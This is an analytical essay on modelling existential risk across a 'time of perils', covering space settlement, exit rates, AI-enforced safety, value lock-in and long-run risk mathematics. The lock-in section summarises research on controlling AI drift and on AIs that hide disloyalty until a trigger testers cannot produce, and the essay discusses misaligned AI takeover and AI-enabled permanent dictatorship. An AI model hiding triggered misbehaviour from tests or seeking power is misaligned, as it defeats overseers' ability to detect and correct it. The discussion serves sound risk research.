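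Thorstad argues that planets would share most of the risk. Space settlements would help with natural disasters and climate change, but these make up a tiny part of Ord's estimate of the total risk. The larger dangers are engineered pandemics and misaligned AI. Thorstad finds it hard to imagine a superintelligent machine that could take over the Earth but not defeat a few colonists on Mars, or terrorists who could kill everyone on Earth with a pathogen but not get it to another planet. Ord also thinks misaligned AI would probably affect every planet if it affected one.

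Settling distant stars might reduce the risk in the very long run. If nothing can travel faster than light, a civilisation spanning many light years could have years to prepare for a disaster spreading from another star. Thorstad accepts this, but expects settlement on that scale to take many thousands of years, and the pessimists' argument works only if the danger ends soon.

Matthew Rendall, who studies international relations, replied to Thorstad in *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024). He argues that a threat that spreads as information, such as an AI transmitted by radio, can spread only if someone receives it. Many settlements would stay in touch with the Earth, but some groups would probably leave for religious or moral reasons, or to preserve humanity, and might cut off all contact. They could use their own AI to enforce the isolation. Others might give up modern technology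 or lose it in a disaster. Only a few settlements would have to survive for humanity to have a long future.

Rendall also doubts that distant settlements would fight, though the philosopher Émile Torres and the political scientist Daniel Deudney have warned of wars in space. Rendall expects long distances to give settlements little to fight about and to make attacks difficult, and he offers the example of Bolivia and Bhutan, which do not go to war with each other.

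Commenters on Rendall's post raised several objections. A hostile AI could send an armed probe, which is much easier than sending colonists, so it would not need a radio receiver. A spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years, so the solar system offers little protection. Settlements beyond Earth would be fragile because their inhabitants would need advanced technology just to breathe. It is hard to see how they could survive after giving up technology, unless the planet were already habitable.

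Rendall answered that an AI would need a strange set of motives to hunt down isolated settlements, and that defenders would probably have the advantage over such distances. The commenter replied that an AI seeking every available resource would have the same reason to attack a colony on Pluto as an isolated tribe on Earth. This seems right, since being harmless and far away would do little to protect a colony from such an AI.

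Isolation could still reduce the shared risk. Suppose there are ten settlements and each has an independent 10% chance of surviving a disaster that threatens them all. The chance that at least one survives is 65%, so a 10% risk of such a disaster becomes a 3.5% risk of extinction. But an AI that could break through one settlement's defences could probably break through others, so the true benefit would be smaller. Even if some people survived, it would probably still be an existential catastrophe if they had all permanently given up technology. Rendall accepts that settlement could also create new dangers, and that the outcome could be bad overall if most settlements became dystopias.

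Settlement is therefore better modelled as a reduction in the hazard rate than as an end to the time of perils. A chain can include a state in which humanity has several settlements. This state would leave out most local risk, but it should keep the share of pandemic and AI risk that could reach every settlement.

### How long the perils would last

There is no timetable for wisdom to end the period of high risk. In the 2024 simulation, growth could take about seven centuries to bring the risk down to 1% per century, and Aschenbrenner described the earlier curve as lasting hundreds or even thousands of years. Settlements within the solar system might come much sooner, but they would not remove the shared risks. If Thorstad is right, settlements far enough apart to help with those risks would take many thousands of years.

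The next table applies such delays to the running example, in which 15% of civilisations in danger go extinct each century. In the middle column, exit is equally likely in every century, so an average wait of seven centuries means an exit rate of about 14% per century. In the last column, safety arrives after exactly the given delay.

| Wait for safety | Chance of becoming secure, if exit can happen at any time | Chance of becoming secure, if the wait is fixed |
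|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 77% | 72% |
| 4 centuries | 62.5% | 52% |
| 7 centuries | 49% | 32% |
| 20 centuries | 25% | 4% |
| 100 centuries | 6% | 1 in 11 million |

The two columns differ because a constant exit rate lets some civilisations escape very early. That could be reasonable for wisdom, since a political change might come at any time. It is wrong for settling distant stars, which nobody could do in the next century, so a modeller who uses one there will be far too optimistic. Growth fits neither column well, because the risk fades over centuries rather than ending at a single moment. For growth, the modeller can instead enter a lower hazard rate for each successive century.

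On these estimates, an exit rate of 25% per century looks high for economic growth and far too high for distant space settlement. For wisdom, the rate is a guess. Someone who expects humanity to be safe within a century or so is probably expecting advanced AI to bring the danger under control, a route that Thorstad's paper sets aside.

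## Whether advanced AI could end the dangerous period and fix what follows

Advanced AI could bring the danger under control much sooner than economic growth or distant settlements, provided it can enforce rules that nobody can break. Carl Shulman, who researches AI and existential risk, relies on this idea when he predicts that humanity will probably be safe within a few centuries. Other writers use the same idea to warn that a government could hold power for millions of years. A modeller who uses AI to justify a high exit rate therefore has to take this warning seriously too.

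### Shulman's reasons for expecting safety

Shulman made the argument in 2022, in a comment on the forum post *The discount rate is not zero*. The post argues that the risk of catastrophe will never disappear, because old threats linger, people keep inventing new ones, and dangerous technology gets easier to obtain. It adds that an aligned AI might later become misaligned, so people would always have to guard against it. It estimates that humanity can expect to last another 8,200 years, equivalent to a constant risk of about 1.2% per century.

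Shulman thinks it quite likely that the risk will instead approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. The encyclopedia entry *Time of perils* lists his seven reasons:

- Wealth and technology will protect people from every natural disaster.
- Cheap detectors, barriers and sterilisation will stop biological threats.
- Advanced technology will let countries that stay out of a nuclear war survive its effects on the climate.
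- Local production will replace long supply chains, so industry can regrow after a disruption.
- Space settlements will survive local disasters.
- Aligned AI will block misaligned AI and many other threats.
- Advanced technology will make stable policies possible, such as a permanent ban on war with weapons of mass destruction, enforced by AI police. Shulman expects the world to bounce around until it lands in some stable situation.

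The first five reasons make particular disasters rarer or less deadly, but only the last two deal with a hostile AI. The last two also back up the others. For example, if sterilisation would not work against an engineered pathogen, AI police might still stop anyone from making it. Most of the argument therefore depends on AI that enforces rules reliably.

One reader objected that hostile AIs could still destabilise a world that had an aligned one, and suggested a risk of 1–5% per century from this source alone. Shulman replied that a rogue AI is dangerous today because it would have room to grow. The solar system could support trillions of AGIs for every person now alive. Once aligned AGIs had filled that space, a newcomer would be vastly outnumbered, and AI police would be well placed to catch it. Countries could also jointly build and inspect the AIs that enforced treaties between them.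 He put the remaining risk at about one in a million per century, excluding exotic possibilities such as someone switching off a simulation humanity lives in.

Another commenter pointed out that a bigger civilisation has more people who could cause a disaster. Ten laboratories that handle the deadliest pathogens might be acceptably safe when a hundred would not be. A cold war among 20 powers would have 190 pairs of rivals, compared with one pair in a cold war between two powers. The growth that Shulman expects would therefore increase the number of potential threats the AI police had to control.

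Shulman puts the chance of reaching a robustly safe state at more than 50%. In the running example, where 15% of civilisations in danger go extinct each century, any exit rate above 15% puts the chance above 50%. The invented exit rate of 25% is therefore compatible with his view, although his estimate is also a personal judgement.

### The AI-based case in 18 premises

In a report for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of doing good, Bernard examines a strong version of this view, which holds that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly valuable because aligned AI would make humanity safe. He tried to list everything this version would need, and divided it into four broad claims and 18 premises, the first five of which come from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith.

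| Broad claim | Premises |
|---|---|
| Existential risk is high now | 1. Building AI that plans and acts strategically becomes possible and affordable. 2. Developers have strong incentives to deploy it. 3. Aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI. 4. Someone deploys misaligned AI that seeks power. 5. Some of this AI permanently disempowers humanity. 6. Other risks are significant, but do not guarantee extinction before aligned AI arrives. |
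| Aligned AI greatly reduces the risk | 7. It can solve the other existential risks. 8. It eliminates the risk from misaligned AI. 9. It stays aligned indefinitely. 10. Nobody with bad intentions ever controls AI that simply follows its developers' wishes. 11. No unknown danger remains. |
| The future is long, large and good | 12. Aligned AI produces a great deal of value. 13. The lives of humans and their descendants are good. 14. Animals' lives are not too bad. 15. Digital minds matter, and their lives are not too bad. 16. Humanity does not meet aliens. |
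| Morality gives this future great weight | 17. The value of a future is the sum of the value in it. 18. Future lives count for nearly as much as present ones, or at least do not count for less the later they come. |

Bernard does not estimate the probability of any premise, but he thinks low credence in the whole case is reasonable. Anyone who relied on this case alone would have to base their decisions on a probability below 1%. To illustrate, he supposes that all 18 premises are necessary, independent and equally likely. If each has a 75% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is 0.56%. At 50% each, it is one in 262,000.

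He acknowledges that this calculation might be criticised as an example of the multiple stage fallacy. People hesitate to give high odds to any single stage, so dividing an event into more stages can make almost anything look improbable. In the standard example, from Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages in 2015, gave him about even odds at each, and arrived at a chance of roughly 2%. By the following March, prediction markets gave Trump about a 75% chance, which could mean an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of getting through the convention if he did.

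Multiplying the probabilities is fair if every premise is necessary and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. Bernard's illustration meets neither condition. When a commenter pointed out that AI could create a time of perils without any other risk, Bernard agreed that the argument does not need all of premise 6. He also said that it needs only the four broad claims. At 75% each, the chance that all four are true is 32%. That figure is too generous, because a broad claim that depends on five premises should be less likely than any one of them.

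The relevant premises also depend on the question. Bernard's subject is the value of reducing risk, whereas someone setting an exit rate needs only the chance that AI makes humanity safe. Premises 12 to 15, 17 and 18 are about how much a safe future would be worth, so they don't affect the exit rate. Premise 3 affects the two questions in opposite ways. If aligned AI were easy to build, Bernard's case would fail because AI would pose little danger, but humanity would be more likely to reach safety. The exit rate depends mainly on premises 7 to 11, Bernard's five conditions for security through aligned AI. If each had an independent 75% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be 24%.

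Correlation between the premises can matter even more. Suppose the world is equally likely to be favourable, with each premise 95% likely, or unfavourable, with each 55% likely. Each premise still has a 75% chance overall, but the chance that all of them are true is much higher than if they were independent.

| | Premises 7 to 11 | All 18 premises |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24% | 0.56% |
| Correlated | 41% | 20% |

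The bottom right figure is unrealistic, since no engineering discovery makes a moral premise more likely to be true. Some correlation among premises 7 to 11 is reasonable, but some may conflict. Bernard notes that developers might have to limit an AI's abilities to keep it aligned, and a weaker AI would be less able to handle other dangers.

Breaking a question into parts can also make an outcome look too likely. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start with the premises that AI will become extremely powerful and that, if it does, it will destroy humanity. They then classify the ways either premise could be false, which they call survival stories. Humanity survives if any one of these stories comes true. If there are four independent stories, each with a 25% chance, the chance of survival is 68%. With eight, it is 90%, so someone who splits each story in two without lowering the probabilities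 will be too optimistic.

Humanity could also survive AI without becoming secure. In one story, scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, and in another, humanity bans the research. In either case, humanity would still face nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, without the AI that was supposed to control them.

Bernard is least sure of premises 7, 8 and 9, and finds premise 11 the least plausible of all. These premises determine the exit rate, so removing the dispensable premises raises the estimate far above 1% but does not justify near certainty.

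### How an institution could last for millions of years

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman, is the most detailed defence of the idea that AI could stay aligned indefinitely. They argue that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a wide variety of values exactly, and to build institutions that pursue them for at least millions of years and plausibly trillions.

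The institution first has to preserve its values. Written texts record too little for this. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology. With AGI, the institution could instead store whole minds that understood its aims in detail. If people learned to emulate human brains on computers, these could be the minds of its founders.

To protect the stored minds from random damage, the institution could keep several copies and trust the majority. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of being wrong about a piece of data, a majority of three copies is wrong 0.03% of the time, and a majority of five 0.001%. Computers can check their calculations in the same way, by running each step on several machines and using the most common answer. The number of machines needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so increasing a calculation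 from a trillion steps to a million trillion would require about 1.5 times as many machines. An earthquake or a meteorite could destroy every copy in one place, so the institution would also spread them around the world. Only a global disaster or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all.

The institution also needs AI that reliably acts on these values. Nobody yet knows how to build it, Finnveden and colleagues accept, but they think the task is easier than the usual alignment problem for three reasons. First, the AI would only need to be human-level. Second, a dominant institution could ban unaligned AI, so its own AI would not have to compete and its engineers could use slow, expensive methods. Third, small errors in the AI's values might be tolerable. For example, an AI that enforced a weapons ban would not need to handle every borderline case exactly as its makers would have. If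 people never solve alignment, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI to end up ruling the world.

The third problem is drift. AI that acts in the world has to learn, and learning might change its values, as it does in people. Error correction does not help here, because the computer works perfectly and still reaches a new opinion. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several checks:

- Reset each AI often to an earlier state that the institution has tested.
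- For important decisions, start up fresh copies of the original AI, brief them in different ways and let them discuss the answer.
- Use AIs that have learned little to supervise those that have learned a lot.
- Test copies in simulated emergencies, and inspect their internal workings for signs of disloyalty.

A majority vote removes only random drift, so it does not help if the same argument persuades every copy. To prevent this, the institution could keep its AIs away from that argument or, in the extreme, stop all philosophical and technological progress. The tests could also miss an AI that plans to misbehave only after a signal that the testers cannot produce, such as the factors of a particular very large number. Finnveden and colleagues propose supervising the AI whenever such a signal appears, and inspecting it beforehand for such a plan. They also warn that if AIs have morally important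 experiences, treating them this way could be a moral catastrophe.

Finally, the institution has to survive attacks and disasters. Here Finnveden and colleagues assume that it already has uncontested military and economic power. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks the sun, and AIs could survive that by running on nuclear power. AIs would also do every essential job, so no strike or mutiny could bring the institution down.

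Advanced AI systems would make mass surveillance affordable. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent hardware that could probably do at least as much computation as a human brain. At that price, using it to watch one person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year. The price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 each decade. If it fell tenfold per decade, the same surveillance would cost less than $100 a year after 30 years.

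Finnveden and colleagues think the arguments about preserving values and surviving threats are solid. They are less certain about alignment and drift. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but they cannot rule out every cause of change. They are most confident that a society on Earth could remain stable for millions of years, since it could stop changing altogether. Lasting trillions of years would require space travel and some luck with unpredictable physical events. Leaving aside aliens, who might be just as powerful, they think a society this long-lived is more likely than not to be possible, and they would assign that a probability of at least 20%.

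### Why safety and lock-in need similar powers

To stay in control, a dominant institution would need to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, becoming strong enough to rival it, or escaping into space beyond its reach. Finnveden and colleagues point out that every civilisation has to control weapons capable of destroying it, so lock-in would not require extra surveillance for that purpose.

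The two goals differ in how much has to stay the same. Safety might require only a few permanent rules, such as a ban on certain weapons, while everything else could change. Finnveden and colleagues describe an institution that resists every source of change except those it endorses, such as elections or moral reflection. Some of Shulman's protections, including barriers against disease, might not need police.

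Humanity could therefore become safe without locking in a detailed set of values. It is harder to see how AI could enforce safety forever without also giving someone the ability to lock in values, because whoever controlled the AI could add to the rules it enforced. This is why premise 10, that nobody with bad intentions ever controls the AI, is so important.

### From possible to likely

Finnveden and colleagues argue only that extreme stability is feasible. They allow that hardly anyone might want to build an institution whose goals they could never change. But they also give some reasons to expect stability:

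- Even a small chance adds up. If humanity had a 1% chance per century of entering a permanent state, it would have a 99% chance of doing so within 500 centuries. Keeping the chance at zero for that long would itself require something stable.
- A society made very rich by AI could easily afford the cost.
- Rivals who do not trust each other's promises could jointly design AIs to enforce a compromise.
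- AGI could speed up wars and political upheavals so much that leaders would need far more stability just to live out their natural lives in safety.

The historical evidence on how much ageing limits dictatorships is mixed. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that the deaths of leaders were by far the biggest cause of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But Anders Sandberg estimates that eliminating ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. Presumably most dictators lose power before they die of old age, so a longer life would help them much more if AI also protected them from coups and invasions.

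In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill argues that lasting effects are fairly likely, not just possible. He accepts the argument about AI-run institutions and adds several other mechanisms.

Immortality would let the same people rule indefinitely. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind and filling the Politburo, the army and the police with the copies.

Designed beings could carry one generation's values into the next. A dictator would not need surveillance if he could design citizens who sincerely approved of him. Even without a dictator, people might pass their moral mistakes on to every later AI and child. Adults might also alter their own minds, for example to make a religious belief unshakeable.

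**Defence-dominance**, meaning that territory is much easier to defend than to conquer, could make the first division of space permanent, because whoever claimed a star system first could keep it. This could happen soon after AGI arrives. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy and to the galaxies beyond. This kind of lock-in would not require a world government or any other dominant institution.

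Rulers also would not need all the technology at the start. MacAskill describes a government that can count on ten years in power and uses them to secure the next 20, and those to secure the next 40. After ten such periods, it would have ruled for over 10,000 years. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity".

Longer periods are not enough. If the government had a 10% chance of losing power in each period, it would have only a 35% chance of surviving all ten. If it halved that risk after each period, it would have about an 81% chance of never losing power. MacAskill's argument therefore requires rulers to become steadily better at keeping power. His historical examples, such as the medieval crusade against the Cathars and Stalin's purges, show that rulers often try to entrench their beliefs, but they are weaker evidence that rulers can keep those beliefs entrenched for thousands of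 years.

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. If the future now has an even chance of being good or bad, a fall of one third would be like ending the century with the chance of a good future at either about 79% or about 21%.

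He does not derive this figure from a calculation, and it is not the probability of lock-in. A one-in-three chance that events this century settle everything would reduce the expected variance by a third, but so would a partial effect, like the one in the example, that was certain to happen. A modeller would need a permanent state that humanity might enter this century to represent the first case, but only a change in the odds of reaching each later state to represent the second.

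MacAskill also thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, it is more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. Even if none did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. A modeller who values extinction at zero therefore assumes either that nobody would replace humanity or that the replacement would have no value.

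### Doubts about permanence

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) disputed an earlier version of MacAskill's argument, from the book *What We Owe the Future*. He notes that firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, but their values often change. Software does not age either, yet it stops working well over time. Immortality also would not let anyone take over the world, because their rivals could be immortal too. Hanson thinks a permanent takeover would require a single AI to improve so fast that it overpowered everyone else, which he considers unlikely. Even then, he expects its civilisation to face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years.

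The checks that Finnveden and colleagues propose partly answer the worry about drift. An AI-run institution could reload its original AI to ask whether it has strayed from its original aims, whereas a firm cannot bring back its founders. Software often fails because the systems around it have changed, and an institution could prevent that by slowing or stopping change. But an institution that stopped improving its technology would be vulnerable to any rival that kept improving its own. This defence therefore works only if the institution is already dominant, which is the assumption Hanson doubts most.

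Hanson also thinks that some attempts to prevent lock-in would make it more likely. MacAskill's book proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity would make itself safe from catastrophe, then spend centuries working out its values before doing anything irreversible. MacAskill accepted that this would require locking in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in later. Hanson objects that any central power strong enough to manage the process could also impose its own values.

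Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, takes a position between the two in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021). He had argued in a series of essays that this could be the most important century in history, and he considered lock-in one of the weaker parts of his case. He expects technology to remove many causes of change, such as ageing, natural disasters and governments' limited control over their own people. Competition between societies is harder to remove, but it might end if the first country to develop advanced AI gained the equivalent of several centuries' lead, if the major powers agreed to divide up the galaxy, or if settlements in space were easy to defend.

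If competition continued, the outcome might still be predictable. Hanson has argued that the population would expand until everyone had to work almost constantly to survive. Karnofsky adds that the most productive and aggressive beings might then fill the galaxy, even if nobody chose that outcome. He also describes a third possibility, in which the future stays open, perhaps because people deliberately prevented the other two.

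Competition would make lock-in less likely, but it would also threaten safety. Societies that could attack each other with advanced weapons would still be in danger if AI had solved every other problem. If Hanson is right, both a permanent dictatorship and Shulman's permanent weapons ban are therefore less likely.

Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that institutions with different values might also come to agree, for example if there are moral truths that any careful thinker would eventually discover. An institution's original values would then matter in the long run only if it refused to reflect on them, and Finnveden and colleagues hope that few would refuse. MacAskill is more worried about dictators, who never have to justify their views to anyone and are more likely than most people to be sadistic or narcissistic. Hanson doubts that expert deliberation has done much to change values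 so far.

Convergence would make it less important who controlled the first powerful AI. Safety would still be necessary, because institutions would have to survive long enough to finish their reflection, which could take centuries.

### When such AI might arrive

Advanced AI cannot enforce anything until it is built, and forecasts of when that will happen differ widely. The prominent forecasts with the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published in April 2026, forecasts when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's forecasts had moved only slightly earlier by August, when it published *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead,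 2026).

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive became much shorter in November. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), the group's members all expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress substantially. Kokotajlo, the member who previously expected such AI soonest, had given only an even chance that it would arrive before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

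AGI could take much longer to arrive, according to forecasts on the prediction website Metaculus. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) cited forecasts there of a 77% chance of AGI by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2100, on one definition of AGI. That leaves a 23% chance that AGI arrives after 2045 or never.

The dates differ partly because the forecasts use different definitions, and AI could replace AI researchers before it counted as AGI. But the AI Futures Project expects very broad abilities to follow quickly, so definitions don't explain the whole gap. The Metaculus figures are also more than a year older than METR's estimate, which is a reason to give more weight to the earlier arrival dates.

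The choice between 2027 and 2045 makes little difference in a chain with century-long steps, and a little more in one with yearly steps. If Ord's estimates for dangers other than AI are right and the risk is constant, waiting 18 more years would add about 1.5 percentage points of risk. AGI would also not bring safety immediately, since Finnveden and colleagues expect that people might need more time to develop AI that is stable enough.

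A modeller can combine the chance that AGI arrives by a given date with the chance that it brings safety. Suppose there is a 90% chance of AGI by 2100, as Metaculus forecasts, and a 90% chance that AGI does not itself cause a catastrophe, in line with Ord's estimate. If the chance that premises 7 to 11 are all true is between 24% and 41%, as in the illustration above, AI has a 19% to 33% chance of making humanity secure this century.

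The running example's exit rate of 25% falls within that range, but the example applies it again in every later century. AGI can be invented only once, and if it did not bring safety by 2100, there would be much less reason to expect it to do so in the next century. If humanity had a 25% chance this century and none afterwards, its chance of ever becoming secure would be 25% rather than 62.5%. The true figure could be anywhere between the two, depending on how many more chances humanity would get.

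## Setting the risk that remains afterwards

In the running example so far, secure civilisations have faced no risk. If they instead face a constant post-peril risk of *r* per century, they last about 1/*r* centuries on average, so a risk ten times lower makes their expected future ten times longer. The table shows the effect on the running example, in which 62.5% of civilisations reach security.

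| Post-peril risk per century | Average centuries in security | Expected further centuries from today |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 8 |
| 1% | 100 | 65 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 627 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 6,252 |
| One in a million | 1,000,000 | 625,000 |

Few other inputs matter as much as the risk that remains after the transition. If every civilisation reached security, instead of 62.5%, the expected future would be at most 1.6 times as long. By contrast, estimates of the remaining risk differ by a factor of 12,000. *The discount rate is not zero* implies a risk of 1.2% per century, while Shulman, who expects AI to enforce safety, puts it at one in a million. Thorstad's estimates of the value of reducing today's risk also depend heavily on the remaining risk.

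### A disputed default

In Muñoz Morán's model for Rethink Priorities, humanity's expected lifespan can depend heavily on an arbitrary choice of long-run risk. The worked example assumes a 20% chance that humanity dies out over the next 100 years and a risk of 0.01% per year after that. Muñoz Morán picked the 0.01% figure "for no particular reason", and it is also the default in the accompanying software. With these numbers, humanity can expect to last about 8,100 years if nothing else ends its future, compared with 80 million years under Shulman's long-run risk.

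A reader calculated that a civilisation with a constant 0.01% annual risk has about a 10^−43 chance of lasting a million years, and concluded that the model in effect rules out long-lived advanced civilisations. A civilisation that had already lasted two million years after its time of perils would seem to have a decent chance of lasting a third million, but under the model that chance is still 10^−43. The reader argued that, in general, a constant risk of 1/*n* per period gives wildly implausible results far beyond *n* periods.

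Muñoz Morán replied that nobody should anchor on the defaults, which are based on too little data and could be too optimistic or too pessimistic. An annual risk of 0.01% means a 99% chance of surviving each century, which sounds less extreme. Muñoz Morán accepted that a much smaller figure might be more realistic and agreed that the risk was unlikely to stay constant for long, but had no strong intuition about whether it would rise or fall over the coming millennia.

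This is a fair defence of the number, but not of keeping it constant. Ord's example of existential security also starts with a risk of 1% per century, so the two models give similar risks for the next few centuries. After 100 centuries, Muñoz Morán's default gives a civilisation a 37% chance of still existing, compared with more than 90% in Ord's example, where the risk falls by a tenth each century. The unit also matters, because applying the 0.0001 per century instead of per year would raise the chance of lasting a million years from 10^−43 to 37%.

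Economists have the same problem when they discount the future to allow for possible extinction. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% risk of extinction per year. *Extinction risk and longtermism* accepts the resulting 90% chance of surviving a century as plausible, but considers the chance of surviving 10,000 years, which is less than one in 22,000, much too low.

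One reason to expect better odds is that some dangers are step risks, which humanity incurs only once, and others may not exist at all. Whether a feared technology is possible does not change from year to year, so humanity does not run that risk afresh each year. Some development might also make humanity permanently safe, and the essay puts the chance of this at 5 or 10%. Even at 5%, the chance of surviving 10,000 years would be about 1,100 times higher than the Stern Review's rate implies.

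### When a civilisation can survive for ever

A constant risk above zero, however small, eventually destroys every civilisation. If the risk changes over time, the chance of surviving for ever is the product of the chances of surviving each century:

(1 − *r*₁) × (1 − *r*₂) × (1 − *r*₃) × …

As long as no single risk is 100%, this product is above zero exactly when the sum *r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ + … is finite. This is because the logarithm of 1 − *r* is close to −*r* when *r* is small, so the logarithm of the whole product behaves like minus the sum. The chance that a catastrophe ever happens is at most the sum, which gives a quick way to check a model.

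| Risk in successive centuries | Sum of the risks | Chance of surviving 10 centuries | 100 centuries | A million centuries | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10%… | Infinite | 35% | 0.003% | Almost 0% | 0% |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%… | Infinite | 74% | 59% | 24% | 0% |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%… | 20% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |

In the second row, the risk in each century is 10% divided by the number of the century. The risk falls towards zero, but so slowly that every civilisation eventually dies out. In the third row, the risk halves each century, and 81% of civilisations never suffer a catastrophe.

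Ord recommends treating the total risk as a "risk budget" for humanity's entire future, which he sets at 10% in his example. According to the passages quoted in *What is existential security*, he thinks the risk could keep falling without ever-increasing effort. This is because knowledge about existential risk and institutions that manage it would keep helping in later centuries, and there may be only a limited number of dangerous technologies to discover.

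In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2023) is less confident that total risk will fall, because most of the existential risks that worry people today were unimaginable a hundred years ago.

Muñoz Morán models a falling risk as *r*(*t*) = *r*₀ × e^(−λ*t*) + *r*∞. The first term shrinks towards zero at a rate set by λ, and *r*∞ is a floor below which the risk never falls. A floor above zero makes the sum of the risk over time infinite, so it rules out surviving for ever, just as a constant risk does. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* reports that the value of reducing risk is finite in all 20 scenarios it considers, even in a universe that lasts for ever. This is one of the model's main results, and Muñoz Morán's proof of it requires a long-run risk above zero.

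Keeping backups is another way to make the sum finite. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, consider an entity that stores copies of itself in different places and replaces any that it loses. As with space settlements, each extra copy lowers the risk of losing all of them at once, if their risks are independent. A fixed number of copies only postpones the end, so the number has to keep growing, but it can grow as slowly as the logarithm of time. If the copies were settlements that each had a 10% risk per century, nine would be enough after a million centuries, and 13 after a billion.

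Two settlements can be enough if the risk to each is also falling. If humanity had two independent settlements, each with the risks in the second row of the table, the risk of losing both in the same century would fall as the inverse square of time. The chance of surviving for ever would then be 98% instead of zero.

Sandberg and Armstrong expect shared risks to dominate in practice, and these must have a finite sum of their own.

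### Averaging over uncertain rates

As with the risk during the perils, a modeller who is uncertain about the post-peril risk should average the results for each possible rate, not the rates themselves. If the risk is constant, but equally likely to be 1% or 0.01% per century, a secure civilisation would last 100 centuries on average in the first case and 10,000 in the second, so its expected duration is 5,050 centuries. Averaging the rates first would give 0.505%, which implies only 198 centuries.

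The possibility of the lower rate accounts for about 99% of the expected 5,050 centuries. This average is a poor guide to how long a civilisation will probably last, since half of all civilisations in this example would last less than 340 centuries.

The economist Martin Weitzman found the same pattern in discount rates. Over long periods the lowest plausible rate dominates, because possible futures with higher rates soon contribute almost nothing. Shulman used this result against *The discount rate is not zero*. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the post is right about a 1.2% risk per century and a 10% chance that Shulman is right about one in a million. Humanity's expected duration is then about 100,000 centuries. Being certain of Shulman's estimate would multiply this by only ten, whereas ruling it out would divide it by more than a thousand.

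When the annual extinction risk is uncertain, the equivalent known rate falls towards the lowest possible rate as the period gets longer. *Extinction risk and longtermism* cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks the Stern Review's rate of 0.1% per year is at least ten times too high. If the true rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.01% per year, the chance of surviving a century is the same as with a known rate of 0.054%, close to the average of the two. The equivalent rate is 0.017% over 10,000 years and 0.011% over 100,000.

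A commenter on *The discount rate is not zero* pointed out that economists have argued about Weitzman's result. In 2004, Christian Gollier showed that judging investments by their expected value at a future date, rather than today, makes the highest rate dominate. Most economists who have joined the debate since still accept something like Weitzman's conclusion, though for different reasons. The dispute does not affect survival probabilities, because the chance of surviving to a given date is the average of the chances under each possible rate.

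Uncertainty about the risk can even make the expected duration infinite. Suppose that the risk per century is constant and equally likely to take any value between 0 and 100%. The chance of surviving *n* centuries is then 1/(*n* + 1), which is 50% for one century and 1% for 99. This chance falls towards zero as *n* grows, so humanity is certain to die out eventually. But the expected number of centuries survived is the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which grows without limit.

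The average is infinite only because of risks very close to zero, and no evidence available today could show how likely it is that the risk is that low. A modeller can avoid an infinite result by ending the calculation when the universe can no longer support life. Even then, the average may depend mostly on a guess about tiny risks, so the chance of lasting, say, 1,000 or 10,000 centuries is also worth reporting.

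The modeller can include two possible rates in a chain by replacing the secure state with two, one for each rate, and dividing the exit rate between them. In the running example, 12.5% of perilous civilisations would move to each of these states per century.

### Dangerous periods that return

A civilisation might also leave one time of perils and later enter another. Muñoz Morán represents this with the *great filters* model, in which humanity faces one or more periods of unusually high risk, each followed by a low-risk era. A model with *F* filters has 2*F* eras, each with its own length and constant risk. The time of perils model is the version with one filter. Muñoz Morán suggests that later filters could include the need to escape the dying Sun or an encounter with powerful and hostile aliens.

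A second filter makes a moderate difference. In Muñoz Morán's worked example, humanity could expect to last about 8,100 years. If it faced a second filter after 500 low-risk years, also lasting 100 years with a 20% risk, the expected duration would fall by 18%, to about 6,600 years, because the second filter removes a fifth of the expected years after it. In Muñoz Morán's own results for interventions with brief effects, a second filter similarly lowers the value of reducing risk by 18 or 19%, although the summary of Muñoz Morán's report gives the fall as about 25%.

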